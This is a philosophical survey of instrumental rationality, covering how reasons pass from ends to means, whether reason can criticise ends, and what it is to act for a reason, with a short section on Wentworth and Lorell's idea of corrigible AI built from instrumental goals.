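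The formula handles superfluous means well. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she adds Drug 2, it will neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which will also relieve the pain. Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but the patient would have been relieved without it. Even the slightest drawback to giving Drug 2 seems enough to settle that the doctor shouldn't give it, which suggests that she has no reason to give it. This counts against the sufficiency principles for reasons, including the weak one. Necessary means can't be superfluous, since the agent won't achieve the end without them.

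One could reply to that argument that the patient's pain gives the doctor equal reason to add Drug 2 and to leave it out, so any drawback decides between them. Bedke describes this reply to a similar argument about pressing a button. Relief is certain whether or not the doctor adds the drug, so on his own account adding it has a weight of 0.

Broome's case is harder for Bedke. Killing yourself is at least as likely as eating lunch to keep you from feeling hungry this afternoon, so on his view it gets at least as much weight. According to Kiesewetter and Gertken, Bedke has relied elsewhere on Schroeder's explanation of why that conclusion sounds wrong.

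### Acting for the sake of the end

In all these principles, the reason for the means is a reason simply to do M. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, he has time this afternoon either to visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, and he must cross a river to visit Gilly. But if he has decided on the exhibition, crossing the river would be pointless, and it is hard to see what would count in favour of it.

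Kolodny can explain this through probability. If White intends to see the exhibition, he probably won't visit Gilly even if he crosses the river, so he has little reason to cross. White objects that this makes reasons depend too much on the agent's decisions. If he has much stronger reasons to visit Gilly but wrongly settles on the exhibition, his reason to walk south becomes stronger than his reason to walk north, just because he made the wrong choice. Bedke's formula seems open to the same objection, since it also treats the agent's later actions as something to predict.

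White proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to do a means M *in order to* do an end E. In his example, he has a reason to walk-north-in-order-to-visit-Gilly, whatever he has decided, but no reason to walk north for its own sake. He compares this to having a meeting at nine, which gives you a reason to reach the office a few minutes before nine. Arriving then means arriving before noon, but it would be misleading to say that you have a reason to arrive before noon, because that suggests arriving at eleven would be good enough.

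This also explains why some excuses are bad. Suppose White has strong moral reasons to join a protest, and equally good reasons to visit his mother in hospital instead. If he skips the protest to watch television, he can't justify it by pointing out that the protest would have kept him from his mother, because the reason he had was a reason to skip it in order to visit her.

For means that aren't necessary, White starts with a whole course of action that would achieve the end and has no superfluous parts. On his view, the agent has a reason to take each step as part of that course of action and for the sake of that end. If dinner would be a good way to thank someone, the agent has a reason to book a table in order to thank them by taking them to dinner. So the doctor has no reason to give Drug 2, because it is superfluous. White deals with cases like the old don by treating the principle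 as defeasible, so that moral considerations can cancel a reason as well as outweigh it. This gives the right answer, but he doesn't say when moral considerations cancel a reason.

White considers a case adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and kill him, and the doctor would give it only out of revenge. It seems absurd that her motive could remove the reason to give it. White replies that her intention is not a condition of having the reason. Whatever she intends, she has a reason to give-the-drug-in-order-to-relieve-the-pain. If she gives it out of revenge, she doesn't do what she had reason to do. This reply is less convincing than White suggests, because a colleague deciding whether to stop her would care about the patient's pain and wishes, and these seem to count in favour of his getting the drug, whoever gives it and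 whatever their motive. White's principle is more convincing about steps that are useless unless the agent goes on to take others, such as crossing the river. The principle also does little to explain how strong a reason is. It implies that Procrastinate and Dispatch have the same reason to accept in order to write the review, and White offers no principle for efficiency or risk.

O'Connell (2024) argues in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* that an agent's reasons for pursuing an end directly determine what counts as a means to it. Most philosophers, by contrast, assume that whether one action is a means to another doesn't depend on why the agent thinks the end worth pursuing. O'Connell argues that this assumption makes it impossible to explain how agents identify means at all.

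Suppose Nadia can reach an interview by ten in the back of a coal lorry. If she is going because she wants the job, the lorry hardly seems like a means to what she is after, since she would arrive covered in soot. If she is going only because she'll lose her unemployment benefit unless she attends, the lorry serves her purpose well. Defenders of the usual assumption can reply that the lorry is a means to being there by ten in both versions, but that in the first her end is to be there *and make a good impression*. O'Connell's view is most plausible when nobody could describe the end in full. Nadia would also reject a lift that left her too tired to speak, or one from the firm's main competitor, and she can tell that these are useless because she knows what the interview is for.

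The view also offers an answer to Broome. People want to stop feeling hungry so that they can be comfortable, and death doesn't make anyone comfortable, so death isn't a means to what they want. Raz mentions a related point, that not feeling hungry may presuppose being alive, but he notes that this doesn't help with the case of a man who kills his aunt to get the bus fare home. The fare would get him home, and he would have everything he wanted from being there.

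O'Connell concludes that agents can specify means to their final ends, the ones they don't pursue for the sake of anything else, only if they see those ends as good in themselves. The coal lorry example doesn't support a claim that strong, and Wallace's example of the abusive message counts against it, since the sender can work out the means to an end in which he sees nothing good.

### Means that wreck the rest of the plan

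Ryan Millsap describes a baker, Kenny, who has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is necessary for the display, so by Weak Reasons Necessity he has a reason to bake one. Baking a giant loaf is sufficient for baking a loaf, so by Weak Reasons Sufficiency he has a reason to bake a giant one. But the giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. Together, the two principles imply that Kenny's reason to make the display gives him a reason to do something that would ruin it.

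Applying the two principles in turn can produce a reason for anything. Suppose that Nadia has a reason to go to the interview. She can't go without either going or singing in the street, so she has a reason to do one or the other. Singing in the street is sufficient for doing one or the other, so she has a reason to sing in the street. Ought Necessity and Ought Sufficiency together have the same problem.

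Kiesewetter and Gertken show how to block these derivations, even on the view that reasons transmit to every means. Only final reasons transmit, and a final reason for an action doesn't depend on the action being a means to something else. Kenny's reason to bake a loaf comes from the display, so it isn't final and can't transmit to the giant loaf. The giant loaf isn't a means to the display, so it gets no reason from the display either. Bedke gets the same result by calculating every weight from the agent's ultimate ends. The giant loaf leaves no chance of a display, so its weight is 0.

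Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, draw a broader lesson from a similar case, in which someone's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake and he has run out of cocoa powder. It doesn't matter for his goal if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but if it melts just after he gets the cocoa, he can't bake the cake. So the subgoal of getting cocoa comes with an implicit constraint, which the final goal lacks, that he not make his other subgoals much harder to achieve. Kenny's loaf is a subgoal of this kind, and the giant loaf violates the constraint.

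They then move to a restaurant, where a chef bakes the cake to help the restaurant succeed in the long term. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he should avoid wasting any ingredient that might be useful. Other chefs are working too, so he should put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Nearly every task in the kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about his own cake might seize these for himself, but one who wants the restaurant to succeed will keep them available to everyone.

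The AI safety researchers Wentworth and Lorell think this behaviour resembles corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it and not to get in their way. They acknowledge that a chef devoted to the restaurant might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. But people with very different goals need many of the same things, so an agent that avoided interfering with those common subgoals everywhere would mostly stay out of everyone's way. They therefore suggest building an AI with no final goals, only instrumental ones.

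The first step is sound, but the contrast with final goals depends on giving the cook only one. If he also wants, for its own sake, to keep his kitchen in order, he can't melt the oven even after the cake is done. The demand also lapses when something stops being useful. Once the cake is in the oven, the subgoal of getting cocoa gives him no reason to protect the leftover eggs. His reason to protect the eggs and the oven comes from whatever he still needs them for, and any reason a subgoal gives him to protect them comes from the end it serves.

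Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, makes a related objection about the restaurant. The other chefs are working towards the same overall end, and agents who know they share an end will naturally coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, even if that end is final. The taxi driver shows what happens when agents don't share an end. He also needs money, but that doesn't give him a shared end, and it may make him a competitor for the money.

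The proposal to drop final goals has a further problem, because on every transmission principle a means gets its support from something else that there is reason to do. If nothing is worth doing for its own sake, there is no reason to transmit, and so no reason for the loaf, the flour or the clean counter. Wentworth and Lorell are proposing a design, not a theory of reasons, so they could reply that engineers might build a system that respects other agents' subgoals. But that system would then stay out of people's way as something to do for its own sake, which is effectively a final goal. They offer no worked-out formal account of the implicit demands and no trained system that has them, and they list both as research still to do.

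## Can reason criticise ends as well as means?

Reasons can pass from ends to means only if there is a reason to pursue some end. Philosophers who follow Hume usually deny that we can determine by reason which ends to have. Those who follow Kant think we can, because they hold that reason requires us to obey the moral law regardless of what we want. The dispute matters because doing the right thing doesn't always serve a person's ends. If instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality, someone who refuses to do the right thing in such a case need not be irrational.

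### What "all practical reason is instrumental" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several claims that people make with this slogan. One, which is hard to believe, is that means-end incoherence is the only kind of practical incoherence. If Nadia sets off for the interview while believing that she ought to stay at home, her attitudes clash, even though she is taking every means to her end. They also clash if she intends to be at the interview, intends to spend the morning at home, and knows that she can't do both.

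The slogan might instead mean that every reason for an action is a reason to bring about some outcome that the agent wants or that is valuable. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives a counterexample. Someone knocks on a friend's door and waits for an answer. He does this because it is what respecting his friend's privacy amounts to here, not because he is trying to produce as much respect for privacy as possible. If that were his aim, he would have a reason to barge in on one friend whenever doing so would stop two other people from barging in on theirs.

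A third possibility is that all deliberation is about means, so nobody can usefully reflect on whether their ultimate ends are worth pursuing. Elijah Millgram rejects this view, but in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) he explains that it appeals because it is hard to see what could support a decision except that it serves a goal the agent already has. But people also deliberate about what their ends consist of. In an example Sylvan takes from Henry Richardson, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that one salad fits, and decides that it would be very nice. She eats the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light. A Humean can accept this if the diner is only finding out what she wants, but has to deny that she could find out that something she wants for its own sake isn't worth wanting.

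### Desires, values and the man with the button

On a desire-based theory of reasons, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake), taken as a whole. The subjective version of the theory bases these reasons on what would satisfy those desires if the agent's beliefs about the situation were true, while the objective version bases them on what would in fact satisfy those desires. On a value-based theory, the ends people have reason to pursue depend on what is worth pursuing, whether or not anyone wants it.

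The encyclopedia's test case for both theories is a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is to start a nuclear war. He intends to start one, knows that he will do so if and only if he intends to press a certain button, and intends to press it. His attitudes can count as coherent under both theories. But the desire-based theory implies that he ought to intend to press the button, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to.

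Desire-based theories have two main attractions. Bernard Williams and other internalists argue that reasoning can produce a new intention only by working from motivations the agent already has. They conclude that a consideration isn't a reason for the agent if it connects with none of those motivations. Desires also seem to explain why people's reasons differ. Someone who loves dancing has a reason to go to a dance that someone who hates dancing lacks.

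Externalists reply that reflecting on reasons can give people new motivations, just as reflecting on evidence can give them new beliefs. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, adds that doubts about whether pure practical reason can motivate us rest on doubts about whether it requires us to do anything. If it does, Hume's arguments don't show that it can't move a rational person. As for dancing, Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, points out that a value-based theory can leave room for desires. There may be reason to pursue some things whether or not we want them, no reason to pursue others even if we do, and reason to pursue a third group, which could include dancing, only if we want them.

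A desire-based theory still allows some criticism of ends. Suppose a man wants health more than anything else but intends, out of habit, to smoke. Intending to light up would make his means fit his end, but he ought not to intend it, because smoking frustrates his strongest desire. Many Humeans therefore judge each of an agent's ends by its effect on the others. Some also count the desires the agent will have later, so Nadia at thirty could be irrational to ruin her retirement. Derek Parfit asked why anyone who counts an agent's future desires should leave out other people's desires.

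Humeans can also discount desires that depend on factual mistakes. If the madman wants a nuclear war only because he thinks the survivors would be happier, correcting his mistake may remove the desire. But he might know exactly what a nuclear war would be like and still want one more than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason notes that excluding a desire because its object is objectionable means abandoning the Humean approach.

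### Hume's argument and the burning hotel

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood.
2. So an attitude can be contrary to reason only if it can be false, and it can be false only if it represents the world as being a certain way.
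3. Passions, intentions and actions don't represent anything. Hume calls them "original existences", meaning that they are not copies of something else.
4. So passions, intentions and actions can't be contrary to reason.

Nadia's belief that a train leaves at 8:15 is false if no such train runs, but her desire for the job can't be false, because it isn't a claim about how things are. Hume concludes from this that it isn't contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

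Hume seems to allow that reason can condemn a choice of means that won't achieve the end, but he soon explains that the fault lies in a false belief. If Nadia walks to the station to catch a train that no longer runs, reason condemns her belief about the timetable, not her intention to go to the station.

Jean Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya disputes this. On the sceptical reading, our desires, intentions and actions are not subject to any requirement of reason, not even the requirement to take the means to our ends. Hume denies that choosing one's own ruin is contrary to reason, which supports this reading, since on a desire-based theory anyone who chose ruin against their strongest desires would be open to criticism. If the sceptical reading is right, it is a mistake to cite Hume for the view that instrumental reason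 is the only kind of practical reason.

John Broome describes a case that causes trouble for Hume's account. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames consume him. None of his beliefs is false, so Hume can't find anything contrary to reason in what he does, yet he is plainly irrational. Depression, rage or grief can make people fail in the same way even when they understand their situation. If we take Hume's test as a test of instrumental rationality, it also counts some people as irrational who aren't. Someone who takes the wrong road because of a good but outdated map has acted on a false belief, but their intention fits their end.

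The argument's weak point is its second step. Suppose Nadia believes an astrologer who tells her that she will have a lucky journey, and she happens to have one. Her belief was true but unreasonable, because she had no evidence for it. If a belief can be contrary to reason without being false, Hume needs a further argument to show that an intention can't be.

Stephen Finlay argues for scepticism on different grounds in *Against All Reason?*. He says that any requirement of reason to take the means to our ends would have to be one that people could violate but could also reasonably be expected to meet, and he finds no version that passes both tests. He proposes instead that each desire for an end brings its own requirement to pursue the means. The guest would then be failing a requirement that comes from his desire to live, without breaking any general rule of reason. But the madman's desire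 would likewise bring a requirement to press the button.

### Fehige on what is dear to us

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. He thinks the plausibility of this view depends on what we count as an end. On his "Hearty View", to act rationally is essentially to look after what is dear to our hearts. As a first approximation, something is dear to a person if representing it to herself fully and vividly would please her. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap isn't thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him, because the thought of them being happy would please him.

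Fehige refines this to handle awkward cases. A drug might make someone enthusiastic about anything. A person in a terrible mood might take no pleasure in the thought of something she loves, and someone who has lived in a cosy flat for years may be too used to it to feel joy at the thought of living there. Fehige suggests asking how a person would feel in a cool hour, when she was sober, awake and undisturbed. We can also ask whether she would be happier to think that she has the thing than that she lacks it. The stronger her joy would be in those conditions, the stronger her desire.

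This makes instrumentalism more attractive, because it bases reasons on what people care about rather than on every passing urge. It also allows that people can be mistaken about what they care about. Nadia might pursue a job for years and then realise, when she pictures the working day in detail, that the thought of having it gives her no pleasure. On Fehige's view, the job was not dear to her, at least not for its own sake.

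A critic could say that Fehige has quietly added standards for ends. He says himself that we can adjust the details of "dear" to suit the needs of a theory of rationality. Alex Worsnip raises a similar worry about theories that derive reasons from what a fully coherent agent would want, because substantive values are easy to build into the description of that agent. Fehige can answer that sobriety and vividness are conditions on how a person thinks about something, and don't favour one object of thought over another. This is a fair answer, but it means that Fehige can't fault the madman if vividly imagining a nuclear war fills him with joy while he is calm and sober.

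### Can a norm about means stand alone?

Some Humeans reject standards for ends because they think science leaves no room for objective norms. Hampton replies that the instrumental principle is itself an objective norm. If it binds us, it does so whether or not we want to comply, as it binds the guest on the windowsill. So anyone who denies that there are objective norms should reject the instrumental principle too, and Humeans who want to keep it need another argument against norms for ends. Hampton's reply removes one objection to criticising the madman's end, but it doesn't give a reason to criticise it.

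Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), where she argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. Otherwise, it seems, we could create a reason to do almost anything by adopting an end that it would serve.

This is convincing as a claim about reasons, but less so as a claim about coherence. A poisoner can be incoherent about means and ends in the same way as a doctor, and we can recognise this without any standard for judging their ends.

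Desire-based theorists can accept part of Korsgaard's conclusion. In *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, Dorsey distinguishes two views that philosophers call instrumentalism: that reasons transmit from ends to means, and that nobody has a reason to do anything unless it promotes their ends. The first view doesn't explain where reasons come from, so a Humean has to add that there is reason to satisfy our desires. That is a principle about which ends to pursue, and nobody follows it merely as a means to something else. So even a Humean needs one non-instrumental principle, but it can be much less demanding than the one Korsgaard wants.

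### The Tortoise and the missing intention

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise: if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises for ever without success, because the Tortoise is unwilling to infer anything from them.

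Suppose Nadia is means-end incoherent on the day of the bus strike because she never lets her ends affect what else she intends. Her brother persuades her to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. She now has two ends that require her either to intend to catch the train or to change her mind about something. But since she doesn't act on her ends, the new one makes no difference. Getting her to adopt a third end, that of acting on the second, won't help either.

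Peter Railton uses this regress to answer someone who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" He takes her to be asking whether complying would serve her ends, so her question already shows a commitment to instrumental rationality. The regress shows that this commitment can't be just one more end, which she could drop at will.

The sceptic can resist in two ways. First, she may be asking whether there is any reason to serve her ends, rather than what would serve them. Second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can agree that instrumental rationality is a capacity rather than an end and still ask why she should exercise it, just as someone who is able to hold a grudge can ask why she should hold one. So Railton is right about what kind of thing instrumental rationality is, but this doesn't show that the sceptic has reason to exercise it.

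James Dreier draws the bolder conclusion that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". His means-ends rule, which Jollimore quotes, is that if you desire something and believe that an action will get it, you ought to perform that action. We can usually give people a reason to act by showing them that the action would get them something they want. If Nadia doesn't care about punctuality, her brother can point out that she won't get the job without it. But this won't work on someone who never moves from ends to means. Dreier's conclusion rests on his view that such a person can't be given reasons at all.

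This doesn't follow. Even if people need a certain disposition before any reason can move them, we can't infer from this which reasons they have. The Tortoise still has good reason to believe the two sides are equal, because his evidence supports it, though nobody can get him to see this. The hotel guest likewise has an excellent reason to climb out of the window. The regress also arises outside means-end reasoning. Suppose someone believes it is worth helping a stranger, but such beliefs never affect what he intends. Telling him that it is also worth acting on beliefs about what is worth doing won't help. If the regress shows that instrumental rationality is special, it shows the same about the ability to act on judgements of value.

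Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's arguments and proposes that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. On this view, adding an end doesn't help Nadia because the commitment governs how she treats all her ends. The proposal is compatible with her having other commitments of this kind.

Korsgaard uses the regress to argue against realists, who think that reasons are facts that don't depend on anyone's will. If it is a fact that Nadia ought to be coherent, she can ask why she ought to apply that fact to her actions, and she can ask the same question about any further fact. A realist can reply that anyone who asks why she should do what she ought to do hasn't understood the word "ought". This reply answers Nadia's request for a justification, but it doesn't explain how knowing such a fact would move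 her to get out of her chair.

### Does practical reason need an instrumental part?

Most participants in these debates agree that instrumental rationality is at least a basic part of practical rationality, but Sylvan denies this. He accepts that an agent's attitudes have to fit together, but he thinks the relation between means and ends doesn't explain why they should, or how practical thought is coherent.

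He uses "means" more narrowly than most philosophers do. Laying a block isn't a means to building a toy house, because someone laying a block is already building the house. Buying the blocks isn't a means either, because it only puts the builder in a position to start. By this standard, Nadia's answers to the panel are parts of the interview, and her train journey is a precondition of it.

Sylvan thinks that the difference matters because it affects how people relate to what they do. Someone who eats each bite of a good sandwich as part of eating the sandwich can enjoy every bite, but someone who eats each bite as a means to finishing the sandwich can't, unless they have very strange values. Sylvan thinks that treating our own actions as mere means alienates us from them, as when a factory worker sees no value in the work and does it only for the pay. He argues that rationality can't require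 us to think in a way that alienates us.

That seems too strong. A patient who swallows a foul medicine to get well treats swallowing it as a means, but she needn't feel detached from what she is doing. Sylvan could say that taking the medicine is part of how the patient looks after herself. But the patient sees nothing good in swallowing it except the effect, and that is what most philosophers mean by calling an action a means.

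Alternatively, the means might be tools rather than actions. Sylvan replies that using a tool properly is only one case of treating a thing in the way that fits it, so it needs no special kind of rationality. Putting bread in a toaster is rational in the same way as admiring what is admirable. He also cites Aurel Kolnai's remark that a doctor working out which treatment would cure a patient is only doing theoretical work, which a consultant with no responsibility for the decision could do just as well. This is a good point about finding the means, but the guest on the windowsill has already found the way out, and his failure is practical.

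Sylvan also argues that usefulness for an end can't be what makes an intention rational. He assumes that being rational always makes an attitude better in some respect. But he thinks that an intention gets no value of its own from being useful, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and that the intention isn't even useful if the agent never achieves the end. Raz would reject Sylvan's assumption, because he sees no value at all in a murderer's being rational about his means.

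Sylvan proposes an alternative to means and ends, in which rational people act for the sake of values they hold dear, such as equality, truth or happiness. Someone who values equality and liberty might intend to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of those values, and then intend whatever that involves or requires. This gives Sylvan no new way to criticise the madman, because he allows that an action can be rational relative to a person's values even if there are conclusive objections to those values.

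The proposal also leaves out people who pursue ends they don't value, such as someone who intends to send an abusive message but sees nothing good in sending it. Jay Wallace thinks a theory of rationality should explain the cleverness of people who skilfully carry out activities they don't value. Sylvan replies that they may show skill and theoretical rationality, but no practical rationality. But if the sender fails to intend a means that he believes he has to intend now, his attitudes clash just as Nadia's do, and we can't explain the clash by appealing to a value he is acting for.

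## What makes a choice one made for a reason?

People can do what they have good reason to do without doing it for that reason, like the Chancellor who taxed sugary drinks for her husband's sake and not to reduce child obesity. Nadia could likewise board the 8:15 to talk to an old friend she sees on it, with no thought of the interview. Her end and her belief about the means would still support boarding the train, but they wouldn't be why she did it.

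### Reasons as causes

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers before 1963 were convinced that reasons for action couldn't be causes. Some of them held that we explain an action by fitting it into a pattern. We understand why a driver raises his arm, for example, once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Donald Davidson agreed that a reason fits an action into a pattern, but thought this left out something essential. The driver may know that he ought to signal and raise his arm at the right moment, yet be waving to a friend. He acts on his reason to signal only if he raises his arm *because* he has that reason, and Davidson argued that this "because" is causal.

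On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason meets two conditions:

- They have a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and they believe that this action is of that kind.
- The attitude and the belief together cause the action.

The attitude can be a moral conviction, a long-term goal or a passing urge. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing, even when he gives in. The first condition therefore justifies the action only in the thin sense that the agent saw something to be said for it. The second condition is right about Nadia's case, since it was her wish to talk to her friend that caused her to board.

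One objection was that causes require laws, and explanations by reasons don't seem to provide them. Saying that a man handed over his wallet because someone threatened him doesn't imply that he would always do so in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal claim requires only that some law cover the two events, and that law may describe them in terms of physics rather than as a threat and a response.

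Davidson identifies reasons with the agent's attitudes. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts this with the view that reasons are *what* the agent believes or desires. The second view fits the way people deliberate, but the two can be combined. According to Schlosser in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, the most plausible version of Davidson's model keeps desires in the background. On this version, Nadia's desires explain why the arrival time strikes her as a reason, but they are not among her reasons.

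### The climber and the nephew

Davidson found a problem with his own account. A climber wants to escape the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would justify letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally or for a reason.

Bill Brewer says of this case that "the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant". The climber's thoughts give him a reason to let go, but his grip loosens only because they frighten him. An equally frightening thought that gave him a reason to hold on tighter would have loosened his grip too.

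In Roderick Chisholm's 1966 example, a man wants to kill his uncle for an inheritance. The idea agitates him so much that he drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Both this case and the climber's involve what philosophers call deviant causal chains. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, uses John Bishop's distinction between basic deviance, which affects the link between a person's attitudes and their most immediate action, and non-basic deviance, which affects the link between that action and its results. The climber's case is basic because he doesn't act at all, while the nephew's is non-basic because he drives the car intentionally but doesn't kill his uncle intentionally.

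An obvious repair is to require that events go as the agent planned. Jerome Shaffer proposed that when an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. This seems to handle the nephew's case, since he wasn't using the car to kill anyone. But Keil points out that every course of events departs from our plans to some extent, and plans leave out most details. If a diversion takes Nadia's train through a town she has never heard of, she still gets to the city intentionally. Anyone defending the repair therefore has to say how much departure is too much. The repair also doesn't solve basic deviance, because a climber could decide to let go and then lose his grip out of horror at his decision.

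Alvin Goldman suggested leaving the details to neurophysiologists, who would discover how desires and beliefs characteristically produce actions. Keil doubts that there is any such thing to discover, because he sees no natural difference between normal causal chains and deviant ones. He compares the chains to the effects of a medicine, some of which we call side effects because we don't want them, not because they share a physical property that the main effect lacks.

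Davidson himself despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, and Keil defends him. Even so, while the climber example shows that causation by the right attitudes isn't enough, we still need something like it to distinguish Nadia's boarding to get to her interview from her boarding to see her friend.

### Taking a consideration as a reason

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) describes Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and believes that she is very rich. He also believes that rich people despise favouritism. Yet the thought of her wealth, together with his desire for her good opinion, always drives him to favour her. He acts on his belief that she is rich, but her wealth isn't his reason, because he doesn't see it as counting in favour of what he does.

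Many philosophers therefore add a taking condition, which is that people act for a reason only if they take it to be one. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action defined a motivating reason as one that the agent "takes to favour and justify her action". The 2024 revision begins more neutrally, with the reasons for which someone acts.

The condition can easily demand too much. If taking something as a reason means believing that it is a reason, then Nadia must think both that the train arrives at 9:20 and that its arrival time counts in favour of this train. Schlosser objects that people seldom have such thoughts, because they reason with reasons rather than about them. Children act for reasons before they have reflected on what counts as one, and adults do the same in unfamiliar situations.

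Taking something as a reason may also lead to a regress. If Nadia takes the arrival time as a reason by making a judgement, and she makes that judgement for a reason, it seems that she must take something as a reason for making it, and so on without end. One reply is that taking something as a reason needn't be something she does. Schlosser compares it to the judgements people form while they are busy with something else. But people can also hold beliefs for reasons without doing anything, so the reply works only if taking something as a reason doesn't always need a further reason.

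Believing that a consideration favours a choice isn't enough to make the choice one made for that reason. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument without drawing the conclusion, and Nadia could likewise believe that the arrival time favours the train without this belief moving her. The belief could also move her in the wrong way. The climber may believe that the danger is a reason to let go, and this belief may be what unnerves him.

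Schlosser's own account makes taking a matter of dispositions. Nadia takes the train's arrival time as a reason to catch it, when she is thinking about what to do, if:

1. It seems to her that the train arrives at 9:20.
2. This disposes her to catch it.
3. She is aware that it does.
4. She is disposed to mention the arrival time when the question is what justifies catching the train.
5. The disposition in 4 causes the one in 2 in a non-deviant way.

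She then acts for that reason if taking it as a reason leads her to form an intention, and that intention causes and guides her action, again without deviance. For habits, the fourth condition can be enough by itself. Nadia can lock her front door without thinking and still do it for a reason, provided that her readiness to justify locking it helps to explain why she does.

This account doesn't require a child to have a theory of reasons, but it uses the word "non-deviant" more than once, and that word needs explaining. In Schlosser's view, a causal chain is non-deviant if each link manifests a disposition that makes the next step reasonable. The climber may be disposed to drop dangerous loads when he has reason to, but his slipping hand doesn't manifest that disposition, any more than a glass manifests its fragility when someone melts it. This correctly locates the failure in how the climber's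 reason led to the slip. But we recognise that his hand merely slipped before we know anything about which dispositions he manifested, so "manifest" may only rename what we wanted to explain.

### Asking the agent

The fourth condition comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her view, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, understood as a request for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that", or by explaining that the movement was involuntary. If someone asks Nadia why she is getting up from the table, she can say that she is going to the station. If asked why again, she can say that she is catching the 8:15, and then that she has an interview at ten. Her answers go from the means to the end, the reverse of the order in which she deliberated.

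Anscombe's test rules out both deviant chains without tracing any causes. The climber would say that his hand slipped, and the nephew that he didn't know it was his uncle. "No particular reason" is also an acceptable answer on her view, since someone who gives it accepts the question but has no reason to offer. Someone who doodles while on the phone, for example, can be doing it intentionally.

But people can give the wrong answer when asked why they acted. Davidson imagines a man who poisons Charles and has two motives, to save Charles from pain and to get him out of the way. The man finds the first motive more pleasant to think about, and he may sincerely but wrongly say that he acted on it. When journalists ask the Chancellor why she introduced the tax, she will talk about child obesity, but her answer will be insincere.

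The Chancellor's case is also a problem for Schlosser's account. He notes that people may be ready to offer a reason only because others will accept it, so he requires this readiness to help cause what they do. But suppose the Chancellor chose the tax over other favours to her husband because she could defend it in public. Her readiness to talk about obesity then helps explain her choice, but she still doesn't choose the tax for the children's sake. Schlosser could call this another deviant chain, but then his account needs an independent test for deviance. An agent's answer to "why?" is evidence about their reasons, often the best available, but it doesn't make something their reason. The same caution applies to a language model's explanation of its own output.

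### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

The climber's hand would do the same thing if his reasons changed, which suggests looking at how an action depends on reasons across a range of situations. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of this kind in a 1998 book on moral responsibility. They examine the process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have responded if there had been sufficient reason to do otherwise.

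They look at the process rather than the person's options because sometimes a person has no alternative. Suppose a neighbour is standing behind Nadia on the platform, ready to push her onto the train if she hesitates. She doesn't hesitate, so he does nothing. She couldn't have stayed behind, but the deliberation that led her to board was still sensitive to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza divide this sensitivity into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. It would be too strict to require Nadia to recognise and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise, since weak-willed people are responsible for much of what they do. But it is not enough that some reason, however bizarre, would have changed her behaviour, because a woman who would have missed the train only for a man in a green hat is hardly guided by reasons.

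Their middle position, moderate reasons-responsiveness, demands more of receptivity than of reactivity:

- Receptivity must be regular. The reasons a person would recognise have to form a pattern that others can understand, fit reality at least roughly, and include some moral reasons. If Nadia would see a fare of £100 as sufficient reason to take the bus, but not a fare of £200, we couldn't make sense of her.
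- Reactivity can be weak. There only has to be one possible situation in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same process leads her to do otherwise for that reason.

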